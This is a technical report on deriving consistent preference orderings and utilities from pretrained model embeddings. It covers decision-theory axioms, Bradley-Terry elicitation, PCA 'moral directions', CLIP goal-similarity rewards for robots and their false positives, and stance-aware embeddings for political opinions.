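# Building a consistent preference ordering for an agent from pretrained representations

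## Preferences, utilities and elicitation

A preference ordering ranks outcomes by what an agent prefers, with ties allowed. Any agent that acts on preferences, whether a person, a firm or a program acting for someone else, needs at least enough of an ordering to settle the choices it faces. Preference elicitation is the process of finding out what a particular agent prefers, usually by asking for comparisons or observing choices. Economists, psychologists and engineers often show people pairs of options, record which option each person picks, and infer a ranking from the answers.

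Asking people for their preferences is expensive. Chatbot developers do it on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and the developers then train the model towards the answers people favoured. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that collecting such comparisons well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. Often nobody has supplied any comparisons, because the options are too new or too numerous, or because nobody can reach the person concerned.

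Several proposals try to build the ordering from a pretrained model, which is a neural network trained on general data, such as web text or photographs, before any training on preferences. Web text contains a lot about what people want and avoid, and the network's internal representations presumably reflect some of it. Whether those representations determine an ordering, and whose, depends first on what an ordering is.

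### Orderings and numbers

Write A ≼ B for "the agent finds B at least as good as A". If A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on this relation:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.

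Preferences are coherent when they satisfy a stated list of axioms. In this report, the list always includes completeness and transitivity, although philosophers dispute whether a rational agent's preferences need to be complete.

Real preferences can break both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes an agent choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2 and otherwise ties with it, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. A dealer could keep charging the agent ten cents for each swap to a preferred box indefinitely, provided the agent always thinks the swap is worth ten cents. This "money pump" is the best-known argument for transitivity.

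Preferences can have gaps as well as circles. Someone who has never compared two options may have a preference that a little reflection would reveal. Other gaps could be filled in more than one way, and some perhaps can't be filled at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A method that outputs a full ranking fills every gap, even where the person has no preference to discover. The ranking then includes invented preferences, with nothing to distinguish them from the person's own.

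A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. It represents an agent's preferences if u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. It is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, so any transformation that preserves the order represents the same preferences.

Ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes, are of little use for comparing gambles. Suppose one coin flip is between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second flip now looks better. To compare gambles, an agent needs cardinal utilities, in which the differences between the numbers also carry meaning.

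### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when an agent has such a utility function. They took preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and the prizes may themselves be lotteries. Their four axioms are:

1. Completeness, now over all lotteries.
2. Transitivity, likewise.
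3. Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≼ B exactly when the agent finds "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C".

For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of u, is at least as high. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

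The proof constructs u directly, assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, for every outcome X in between, there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes such that the agent is indifferent between the gamble and X. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is u(X). Independence lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent wants it to be as high as possible.

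Many people violate independence, even though it seems reasonable. In a well-known example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If each gamble is a lottery with 100 tickets, the two pairs differ only in that 66 tickets pay $2,400 under both options in the first pair and nothing under both in the second. Independence therefore implies that the preference should not flip, and no utility function reproduces both choices. A construction that copied people's answers would also copy this incoherence.

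### How elicitation works

Pairwise questions are enough to produce a ranking without utilities. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n outcomes, but most of the answers can be inferred from others by transitivity. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives the standard figure of about n log₂ n comparisons for sorting methods when the answers contain no errors. For 1,000 outcomes, that is about 10,000 questions, compared with 499,500 possible pairs.

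Measuring cardinal utility requires a different kind of question. The classical method is the standard gamble, which roughly follows the proof above in the form of an interview. Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. The interviewer offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff starts at 100%, and the interviewer lowers it step by step until the person prefers Bangkok. If the person is indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam has 0 and Cardiff has 1. A scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences.

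Health researchers put death and perfect health at the two ends of the utility scale. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, the utility of a health state is the chance of perfect health at which the respondent is indifferent between taking the gamble and living in that state for certain. The method is laborious. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, the interviewer went through a descending series of odds with each participant for each of seven intermediate outcomes.

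People also contradict themselves. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people faced with the same risky choice again choose consistently only about 75–85% of the time. The common remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each option has a score s and

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

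When two options have equal scores, the chance of choosing either is 50%. With a gap of 1, the chance of choosing the higher-scored option is about 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. The analyst looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as an approximation to a more complicated process of giving feedback, which seems right.

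Fitted Bradley-Terry scores are always transitive because they are numbers, even if the respondent's answers are cyclic. Their transitivity is therefore no evidence that the respondent was coherent. To judge coherence, one has to check how well the scores reproduce the answers. The scores also look cardinal, but their unit depends on how reliable the answers are. Knowing that a respondent picks Cardiff over Bangkok 88% of the time does not tell us which gambles she would accept. Reading the scores as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities requires a further assumption, which Chen and Liu avoid by asking about lotteries and adding the noise to the expected utility.

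A reward model gives each output or state a score, which developers use to train or select behaviour. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that these scores only have to rank options correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward will do. They are right when the task is to pick the best of several finished answers, but an agent that must weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster also needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is.

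### What a pretrained model supplies

A pretrained network turns every input into lists of numbers, or vectors, called its pretrained representations. A language model cuts a text into short pieces, assigns each piece a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer to predict the next piece. An embedding is a vector that the model assigns to a text, an image or a state of the world. Inputs with similar meanings tend to have embeddings near one another, which is why people hope to find value represented in the same space.

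Ordinary reward modelling already relies on these vectors. In the default design that Lambert describes, developers pass the language model's final vector h for the end of the text through one added linear layer, which gives the score w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They then fit the model to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, usually adjusting the rest of the network as well. Most of what h contains comes from pretraining, and the comparisons determine which direction in the space of vectors counts as better.

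Without the comparisons, we still have h but not w. Much of the work on building preferences from pretrained representations is an attempt to get w, or a substitute for it, from another source.

### Three meanings of "without preference data"

Preference data are recorded comparisons, ratings or choices made by the target of the construction, which is the agent, person or group whose preferences researchers want to represent. Researchers who claim not to use such data can mean quite different things.

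In the strictest sense, the method uses no labels, so no human or machine marks one option as better than another. It uses only the representation, perhaps together with a formal condition such as consistency.

More often the claim is that there are no human labels. A language model answers the comparison questions, and the developers use its answers as they would use a person's. Lambert reports that many people starting new projects do this, or take a ready-made reward model, to avoid gathering data from scratch. The ready-made model has normally been trained on people's comparisons, though not those of the people it will serve. Whether preference data are absent depends on whose preferences are being modelled. The language model's answers are only a stand-in for data about a person, but if the aim is to model the language model's own preferences, they are preference data in the full sense,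 and the exercise is ordinary elicitation with the language model as respondent.

The claim can also mean that the method uses observed or predicted behaviour instead of people's answers to questions. Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of learning a reward function from an agent's behaviour, belongs here. This is the loosest use of the claim, because a person's recorded choices are preference data under the definition above. The claim is easier to defend when a pretrained model predicts what the person would do and nobody has observed her doing it. In both cases, inferring preferences from behaviour requires a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as someone's preference that observing behaviour cannot supply. For example, someone who keeps buying cigarettes while trying to quit may prefer to smoke or prefer to stop, and her purchases are consistent with either.

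### Why coherence alone selects nothing

If a method has no labels and requires only that its output be coherent, it could return any of the six strict orderings of the three holidays, because all six are complete and transitive. The number of strict orderings of n outcomes is n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is 3,628,800 for ten outcomes, and allowing ties adds more.

Coherence rules out most possible sets of pairwise preferences. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) ways to answer all the pairwise questions without ties, and only about one in ten million of these is transitive. But all the transitive orderings are equally good by this standard. Swapping any two outcomes throughout a coherent ordering produces another coherent ordering. Reversing the whole ordering does too, so a check for coherence cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

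Adding the axioms for lotteries makes the problem worse, if anything, because an agent that maximises the expected value of any numbers assigned to the outcomes satisfies all four axioms. There is now a continuum of candidates instead of n!. This would not surprise decision theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the orthodox theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. *Preference*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by pedrochaves, Grognor and Vladimir_Nesov, makes a related distinction between acquiring a user's preferences and modelling them, and treats checks such as transitivity as part of modelling.

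A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so identifying one ordering of 1,000 outcomes takes at least log₂(1000!), or about 8,530, answers. Assumptions about the structure of preferences can greatly reduce this number. Jamieson and Nowak assume that each outcome has a known position in a d-dimensional space and that a person ranks outcomes by their distance from her ideal point. The number of possible orderings of n outcomes then grows only like n²ᵈ. For 1,000 outcomes on a plane, the minimum falls to about 37 answers. Their algorithm skips questions whose answers follow from earlier ones, and on average it needs a number of questions proportional to d log n. They compare this to an optician who can find the right lens among millions of prescriptions with a handful of questions because she knows how the prescriptions are related.

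This is probably the best case for pretrained representations, but it also shows their limits. The map of lenses is the same for every patient, so the optician still has to ask each patient questions to find their place on it. A representation also doesn't always reduce the number of questions needed. If the number of outcomes n is at most d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions, all n! orderings remain possible. Language models' embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the geometry alone may not rule out any ordering of a few hundred outcomes. One would also need to know which few dimensions matter to the person.

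### Four tests

Any construction that claims to fill this gap faces the same four tests.

Preferences over sure outcomes are coherent, in the sense of being complete and transitive, under any method that gives each outcome a fixed score. Methods that work from conflicting comparisons need a step to resolve the conflicts. Coherence is harder to achieve over lotteries. If a method scores only sure outcomes, averaging the scores requires a justification for treating them as cardinal. If it scores descriptions of lotteries directly, the score for "a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff" may not lie halfway between the scores for the two cities, and then the scores are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

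An ordering from a pretrained model might express the preferences of a particular user, the people who wrote the training text, the model itself or nobody. Combining a group's preferences is difficult even with perfect data on each member. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so two people's utilities cannot simply be added, and Lambert points to impossibility theorems in social choice under which no procedure meets every fairness criterion at once. The obvious way to check an ordering is to test whether it predicts later comparisons by the person, group or model it is meant to represent. This requires collecting at least a few comparisons, so a method that builds its ordering without preference data may well need some to show that the ordering is correct.

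A construction should also extend to new options. An interviewer learns about the outcomes she asked about, whereas a function on embeddings can score any option that can be embedded. This is the main attraction of the approach, but also a reason for care, because the function will score even options unlike anything in the data used to build it.

The last test is how the ordering behaves under optimisation. An agent searches for the options that score highest. If each score is the true value plus an error, a search through many options will favour those with large upward errors, and the longer the search, the more the winner's score tends to be due to error. Lambert argues that the reward from a reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, so training against it is prone to over-optimisation and needs restraints. An ordering can therefore agree with a person on nearly every ordinary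 pair of options and still lead the agent to choose something she would hate, because it ranks that option first.

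## Value directions in text and image embeddings

The simplest method is to pick a direction in embedding space and rank outcomes by how far they lie along it. If h(x) is the embedding of outcome x and w is the unit vector in that direction, the score of x is u(x) = w·h(x), the projection of h(x) on w. Reward modelling finds w by fitting people's comparisons. Researchers have also derived w from how the embeddings spread out and from a sentence describing a goal.

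Even a random w would give a complete and transitive ordering, so everything depends on how researchers choose the direction.

### The "moral direction" in BERT

The usual tool for finding w without labels is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the unit vector w along which their projections vary most. This w maximises wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

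Using the first principal component as a scale of value assumes that value is the most salient feature of the examples. Salience is how prominently a pretrained model represents a feature, and therefore how easily an unsupervised method finds it. Salience depends on the examples as well as the model, because PCA measures variance over the chosen examples.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a value direction in the embeddings of BERT, a 2018 language model. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", averaged the embeddings over several phrasings, and ran PCA on the results. A new phrase's score is its projection on the first component. They divided the scores by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", to get a scale from −1 to 1.

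The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance. With another text encoder, the top two components accounted for 12.11% and 7.86%, and the researchers found no single clear direction. They report that BERT's scores correlated well with the judgements of 29 students and of online workers. The scores also extended to phrases outside the original set of verbs, and the researchers used them to steer another language model away from toxic text. But "marry my girlfriend" and "marry my boyfriend" got slightly different scores, which the researchers attributed to gender bias.

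Schramowski and colleagues deliberately picked verbs for positive, neutral and negative actions, using moral scores from an earlier study. Such a list varies strongly in moral tone, so it isn't very surprising that moral tone is the main axis of variation. It is more informative that the same axis gave sensible scores to new phrases.

PCA also doesn't determine which end of the axis is good, because w and −w give the same variance. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), an earlier paper on the same idea, negative values meant morally good and positive values meant morally bad. This is the reversal problem from the previous section. A person has to look at the output and decide which end is good.

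Schramowski and colleagues attribute the morality encoded in these models to the unknown group of people who wrote the training text. They warn against using such models for moral advice.

### One principal component and pleasantness

Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) put the idea to a harder test in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*. They used ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Its utilitarianism part has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Online workers wrote each pair and ranked the two scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the viewpoint of a typical person from the US. Other workers then ranked the scenarios again, and Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues discarded sets with substantial disagreement.

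In one pair, S is "I bought a new toothbrush. The bristles felt soft." In T, the bristles hurt the buyer's gums. The correct answer is that S is more pleasant. The method has four steps:

1. Extraction: feed each scenario to a pretrained model and keep the vector that the last layer produces for the first token (a token is a short piece of text).
2. Normalisation: rescale every coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the dataset, so that no coordinate dominates just because its numbers are large.
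3. PCA: keep only the top few components. With one component, each scenario becomes a single number u.
4. Logistic fit: for each labelled training pair, compute φ = u(S) − u(T) and fit the probability that S is more pleasant as 1 / (1 + exp(−(aφ + b))).

Suppose the soft bristles score 1.2 and the painful ones −0.5. Then φ is 1.7, and if a is positive, the method correctly picks S. Apart from the constant b, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a·u as the score. PCA has already fixed the direction up to its sign, so the labels determine very little.

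The best setting with one component used OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 and reached 73.7% accuracy on the test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. BERT-large reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the labelled ETHICS pairs. With about 4,800 test pairs, the sampling error is around 0.6 percentage points, so the two are roughly equal in accuracy.

This result is striking, but the two figures come from different base models, so they don't show that fine-tuning adds nothing. Also, 73.7% is the best result from many settings. Freire and colleagues list fourteen models and seven prompt templates, which allows up to 98 combinations, and someone without labels would not have known which to use. Some models did much worse. DeBERTa, a family of models from Microsoft, was barely better than guessing with only a few components.

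The 73.7% accuracy came from paired mode, which runs PCA on the differences between the vectors for the two scenarios in a pair. Single mode, which runs PCA on the vectors for individual scenarios, reached at most 68.4%. The researchers had expected paired mode to do better, since people find it easier to compare two scenarios than to judge one alone.

In a later technical report, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) give an accuracy of 73.9% for the same OpenAI model in single mode, with the bare scenario as the prompt. They still think, with low confidence, that paired mode is slightly better on average. The two write-ups of the same project differ by more than five points, which is a good reason not to give much weight to a gap of a few points.

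The two write-ups also differ on prompts. In the 2023 post, the choice of prompt had a substantial but inconsistent effect, and a better prompt for one model could be worse for another. The 2024 report finds that most templates perform similarly when averaged over models. Both can be true, because gains for some models may cancel losses for others. The report also finds that accuracy varies more when the method keeps fewer components, so the one-component version, which needs the fewest labels, is the least dependable.

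In the 2023 post, accuracy rose with the number of components and levelled off at 10 to 50, although the best result in the 2024 report, 81.84%, used 300. With 300 components, the logistic fit learns 300 weights from 14,000 labelled pairs, which makes it an ordinary reward model on a compressed embedding. Only the one-component version comes close to working without preference labels.

### What comes from outside the model

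Even with one component, a good deal of the input comes from people. Their labels fix the component's sign, though very few labels are needed. If the right sign gives 74% accuracy, a majority vote over 25 labelled pairs would identify it more than 99% of the time.

The dataset contributes much more. Freire and colleagues acknowledge in their technical report that their method benefits from a dataset built to isolate the concept of utilitarianism. The two toothbrush scenarios have the same topic, opening sentence and narrator, so subtracting one vector from the other removes most of what they share and leaves mainly the difference in comfort. The workers who wrote the pairs had already decided what should vary. If the researchers had run PCA on descriptions of cities, the first component might well have been population or climate.

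This also limits the accuracy figure to comparisons between partnered scenarios, and the published examples of partners are near-copies of each other. In principle, u also ranks the soft toothbrush against every other scenario in the dataset, including a birthday cancer diagnosis and a sour apple. An agent would need these comparisons across topics too.

Prompts can add further information. One template puts the words "Consider the instantaneous pleasantness of" before the scenario, which names the quality the researchers are looking for. The 73.9% result came from the bare text, so no prompt supplied this information.

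People choose some things they expect to be unpleasant, such as vaccinations and marathons, so an ordering by pleasantness can differ from an ordering by preference. The labels also describe a typical American as online workers imagine one, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed the disputed cases. A person with unusual tastes would disagree with the ordering most often in cases like those.

### Transitivity and lotteries

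Single mode gives every scenario a score, so it guarantees transitivity. The constant b in the logistic fit can tip near-ties towards whichever scenario comes first, but an agent can drop b and rank by a·u.

Paired mode is less straightforward. When the prompt contains only one scenario, the method subtracts two separately computed vectors and projects the result. Projection is linear, so this is still a difference between two scores, apart from a constant, and transitivity survives. But two of the templates in the 2023 post put both scenarios into one prompt, as in "S is more pleasant than T". The formula is then

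φ(S,T) = P(H(f(S,T)) − H(f(T,S))),

where f writes the prompt, H gives the model's vector, and P normalises and projects it. Swapping the two scenarios reverses the difference between the vectors, which is sensible. But nothing forces φ to be a difference between two scores.

For example, the method could give φ(A,B) = 0.4, φ(B,C) = 0.3 and φ(C,A) = 0.2, and so prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If these numbers were differences between individual scores, they would sum to zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. A paired method can therefore be right about most pairs and still fail to produce an ordering. The 2024 report dropped the two-scenario templates, so its single-mode result is better evidence for a utility function than the 2023 headline result.

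Neither mode shows that the scores are utilities over lotteries. The test checks only the order within each pair, so cubing every score would not change the result. Hendrycks and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern when explaining why they collected rankings instead of numerical ratings, but their dataset contains no gambles.

If three scenarios have scores 0, 1 and 4, the cardinal reading implies that people would be indifferent between the middle one and a gamble with a 1/4 chance of the best and a 3/4 chance of the worst. Freire and colleagues didn't test predictions like this. Another check, which needs no new respondents, is to compare the scores from two prompts. If both sets measure one person's cardinal utility, each should be a positive affine transformation of the other. This seems unlikely to hold, given how differently the prompts performed.

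### Rewards from a description of the goal

A second approach doesn't look for a direction in the data at all, because a person supplies it in words. It relies on vision-language models such as CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Training pushes an image and its caption towards vectors that point the same way. A developer who wants a simulated robot to kneel writes "a humanoid robot kneeling", embeds the sentence as g, embeds a picture of the robot's current state as s, and pays the robot a reward equal to the cosine of the angle between them:

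R(s) = g·s / (‖g‖ ‖s‖).

If both vectors have length 1, this is g·s, which is again a projection, with w = g. The person chose the direction by writing the goal. The reward also ranks states by their distance to the goal. For unit vectors, ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2g·s, so the nearest state has the highest reward. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, place such methods among rewards based on the distance to a goal. In Jamieson and Nowak's terms, the goal sentence serves as the person's ideal point, which she states directly instead of answering questions to locate it.

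*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) tests this on eight tasks for a simulated humanoid. "Zero-shot" means that they did not train CLIP further for the tasks. A human rater watched 100 attempts at each task and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

| Task | Success rate |
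|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg, arms crossed | 0% each |

The researchers suspect CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The simulated robot has round feet, so standing on one leg may have been physically impossible.

The successes depended on details unrelated to anyone's goals. With the simulator's original colours, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. Model size mattered even more. Three smaller CLIP models had 0% success at kneeling, and only the largest public one worked, even though agreement between the rewards and human labels had improved smoothly with size. This makes it harder to predict from labelled examples whether a reward is good enough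 to train on.

Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant information from the reward. They wrote a second sentence describing the neutral state, "a humanoid robot", with unit vector b, and drew the line L through b and g. The revised reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²,

where proj(s) is the point on L nearest to s, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 this is the original cosine. At α = 1 only the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts, and anything that differs in other directions, such as the background, drops out. Intermediate values of α mostly worked best, presumably because the line also misses some relevant things. The change brought the reward for kneeling closer to human labels, most of all with small models.

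*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to video. It embedded a whole episode of a robot's behaviour with a model trained on videos of people doing everyday tasks, and gave a single reward at the end. The reward was the product g·s without rescaling, so it depends on the length of the video's vector as well as its direction. With descriptions such as "robot closing green drawer", the robots learned three simple tasks and earned more than twice the true task reward of robots trained by standard imitation methods from one demonstration. On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup, the robot sometimes reached the object but didn't finish until the researchers added a demonstration.

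A demonstration video could also serve as the goal in place of a sentence. When the video showed an odd twirl of the wrist, the trained robot twirled its wrist too, because the embedding encoded both what the demonstrator achieved and how she moved, and the similarity score rewarded both. Sontakke and colleagues used the true task reward to pick the best version of each trained robot. They admit that this reward would not exist in a real deployment, where a person would have to monitor progress instead.

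Similarity rewards extend well to new options because a developer can write any sentence and score any image against it. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes using an off-the-shelf CLIP model to train a single agent on thousands of goals stated in language. The resulting ordering of states reflects what the writer of the sentence wants, as far as one sentence can express it. Rocamonde and colleagues note that the reward will be wrong whenever the description leaves out something the person cares about, and that this gets more likely as tasks get more complex.

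Reinforcement learning also needs more than an ordering, because the agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose the goal pose scores 0.30, a half-kneel scores 0.28 and the transition between them scores 0.20. Over 100 steps, staying in the half-kneel gives a total reward of 28, while 50 steps of transition followed by 50 in the goal pose give 25. If the goal pose scored 0.40 instead, the order of the three states would be the same, but the second plan would give 30 and the agent would prefer it. The agent therefore treats differences in cosine similarity as measures of how much better one state is than another, and CLIP's training gives no particular reason to think that they are.

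### False positives under training

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, looked for cases where similarity rewards are too high, which an agent exploits when it searches for high scores. They altered matching pairs of behaviour and instruction by playing the behaviour backwards, putting "do not" before the instruction, swapping the order of two sub-tasks or removing one. The similarity scores stayed high even though the pairs no longer matched.

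They then trained agents in three video games, using similarity rewards fine-tuned on expert play, an advantage CLIP did not have in the kneeling experiments. In all three games, agents with similarity rewards did slightly or much worse than agents with only the game's own reward. In Minigrid, a navigation game, the two agents with similarity rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for an agent with only the game's own reward and 55.5 for an agent with a reward for exploring unfamiliar states. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the goal was to take a key and leave the room, agents received similarity rewards even for falling off cliffs.

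The proposed fix discards most of the ordering. The agent gets a one-off reward if the similarity passes a high threshold, and the reward is smaller for instructions that trigger it too often. Huang and colleagues set the threshold using known successes. In Minigrid, this raised the weaker similarity agent from 12.4 to 37.5. Adding the exploration reward raised it to 57.7, barely above the 55.5 for exploration alone. The combination gave a real gain in Montezuma's Revenge but stayed well below exploration alone in the third game, Crafter.

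More recent work has mostly confirmed the problem. *MARVL* (2026) reports that CLIP rewards fluctuate even while a robot performs a task perfectly, and that the repair above has not effectively solved the false positives. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a study of several ways to get rewards from pretrained models. In that study, a reward model trained on a language model's comparisons did better than embedding similarity but was also noisy.

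*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that, across 22,000 pairs of real and altered captions for the same image, the alteration lowered the median cosine only from 0.303 to 0.294. The drop was small partly because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after the cutoff, so CLIP could not have registered it.

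The humanoid and game results suggest that similarity works when success is visible in a single realistic picture and few wrong states look like it. Kneeling meets both conditions, but "Turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" does not, because doing the two steps in the wrong order involves the same objects and words.

### Semantic and preferential similarity

All these methods assume that closeness in the embedding space is related to preference. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) examines that assumption for political opinions in online deliberation, where participants write statements and vote on those of others. If people tend to agree with statements close to their own, an organiser could predict their votes on statements they haven't seen.

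Two texts are semantically similar if they are about the same thing in similar terms. They are preferentially similar if a person who endorses one would tend to endorse the other. One participant argued that "it should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. The embedding put this statement closer to an edited version that reversed the opinion, using "illegal" and "has a place" (similarity 0.87), than to a paraphrase that kept the opinion (0.82).

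Blair and colleagues describe this as a failure of invariance. A geometry for preferences should not change when only wording or style changes, and should change when the stance does. To make this precise they split each embedding into two parts at right angles, one that carries stance and values and one that carries everything else, which they call nuisance. Let a be a participant's own statement, p a statement she prefers and n one she likes less. For unit vectors, the difference between the two cosines is

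cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T,

where Δ_S is the contribution of the stance part and Δ_T that of the nuisance part. In their model her utility for a statement depends only on its distance from her own in the stance part, so Δ_T should count for nothing. Cosine gives it the same weight as Δ_S.

This often does no harm on ordinary data, because people who share a stance often share vocabulary. Participants approved of the fifth of statements closest to their own about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than of the furthest fifth. To separate the effect of stance from that of wording, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o rewrite real statements into 875 "hard triplets". Each triplet has an original statement, a match with the same stance in new words, and a distractor with the opposite stance in nearly the same words.

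| Text encoder | Ordinary triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

An encoder that scores 6.3% is almost always wrong. The test shows that the ranking fails when someone deliberately sets wording against stance, and an agent searching for high-scoring text could well run into the same weakness. Blair and colleagues conclude that cosine's success on ordinary data comes almost entirely from nuisance, which goes further than the test allows. The distractors copy the original's wording far more closely than ordinary disagreement does, so they could overwhelm a preference signal that is real but modest.

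The remedy is to train on hard triplets, which the researchers prove favours giving the nuisance part less weight than cosine does. The weight on the nuisance part is λ, and cosine has λ = 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the average of log(1 + exp(−Δ_S − λΔ_T)). If the average of Δ_T for given stance parts is never positive and is sometimes negative, as in triplets where the wording favours the wrong answer, then the loss is rising at λ = 0. Because the loss is convex in λ, it keeps rising up to λ = 1, so any weight from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower loss than cosine does.

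The same argument implies that training shouldn't go on too long. If the nuisance always favours the wrong answer, the loss can fall further with a negative λ, which would reward people for sharing an opinion in *different* words. Blair and colleagues therefore stop training before it converges. The theorem doesn't determine when to stop, so they chose the number of triplets using validation data.

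The training triplets were entirely synthetic. One language model wrote opinions on 2,000 political and social issues, and another rewrote them into matches and distractors. Training sentence-T5-XL on these triplets raised its accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0% on hard triplets and from 65.2% to 68.6% on ordinary ones. The gain on ordinary triplets is more informative because the hard test used the same rewriting prompt as the training data. That gain was uneven across the eleven datasets. Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.4% on a conversation about Brexit but fell from 69.2% to 61.9% on one about universal basic income.

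This construction uses no human labels, in the looser sense of the previous section. Language models determined which rewrite kept the stance, and no participant's vote went into the training triplets. But the method still needs an opinion written by each participant, because it measures distances from that opinion.

When votes on a topic are available, Blair and colleagues get better results with a simpler method. They leave the encoder unchanged, learn a linear map from the embedding to 20 dimensions, and rank statements by distance in the smaller space. For participants whose votes were not used to fit the map, this method reached 77.6% on ordinary triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, without training on hard triplets. A more flexible nonlinear map did worse on both.

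So the frozen embedding already contained much of the information about stance, and people's votes were used to find it. Around 50 labelled comparisons on a topic were enough to outperform the encoder trained on synthetic triplets. Once a group has supplied these comparisons, a newcomer only has to write down an opinion to get a ranking of everyone else's statements.

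## Preference labels chosen for consistency with one another

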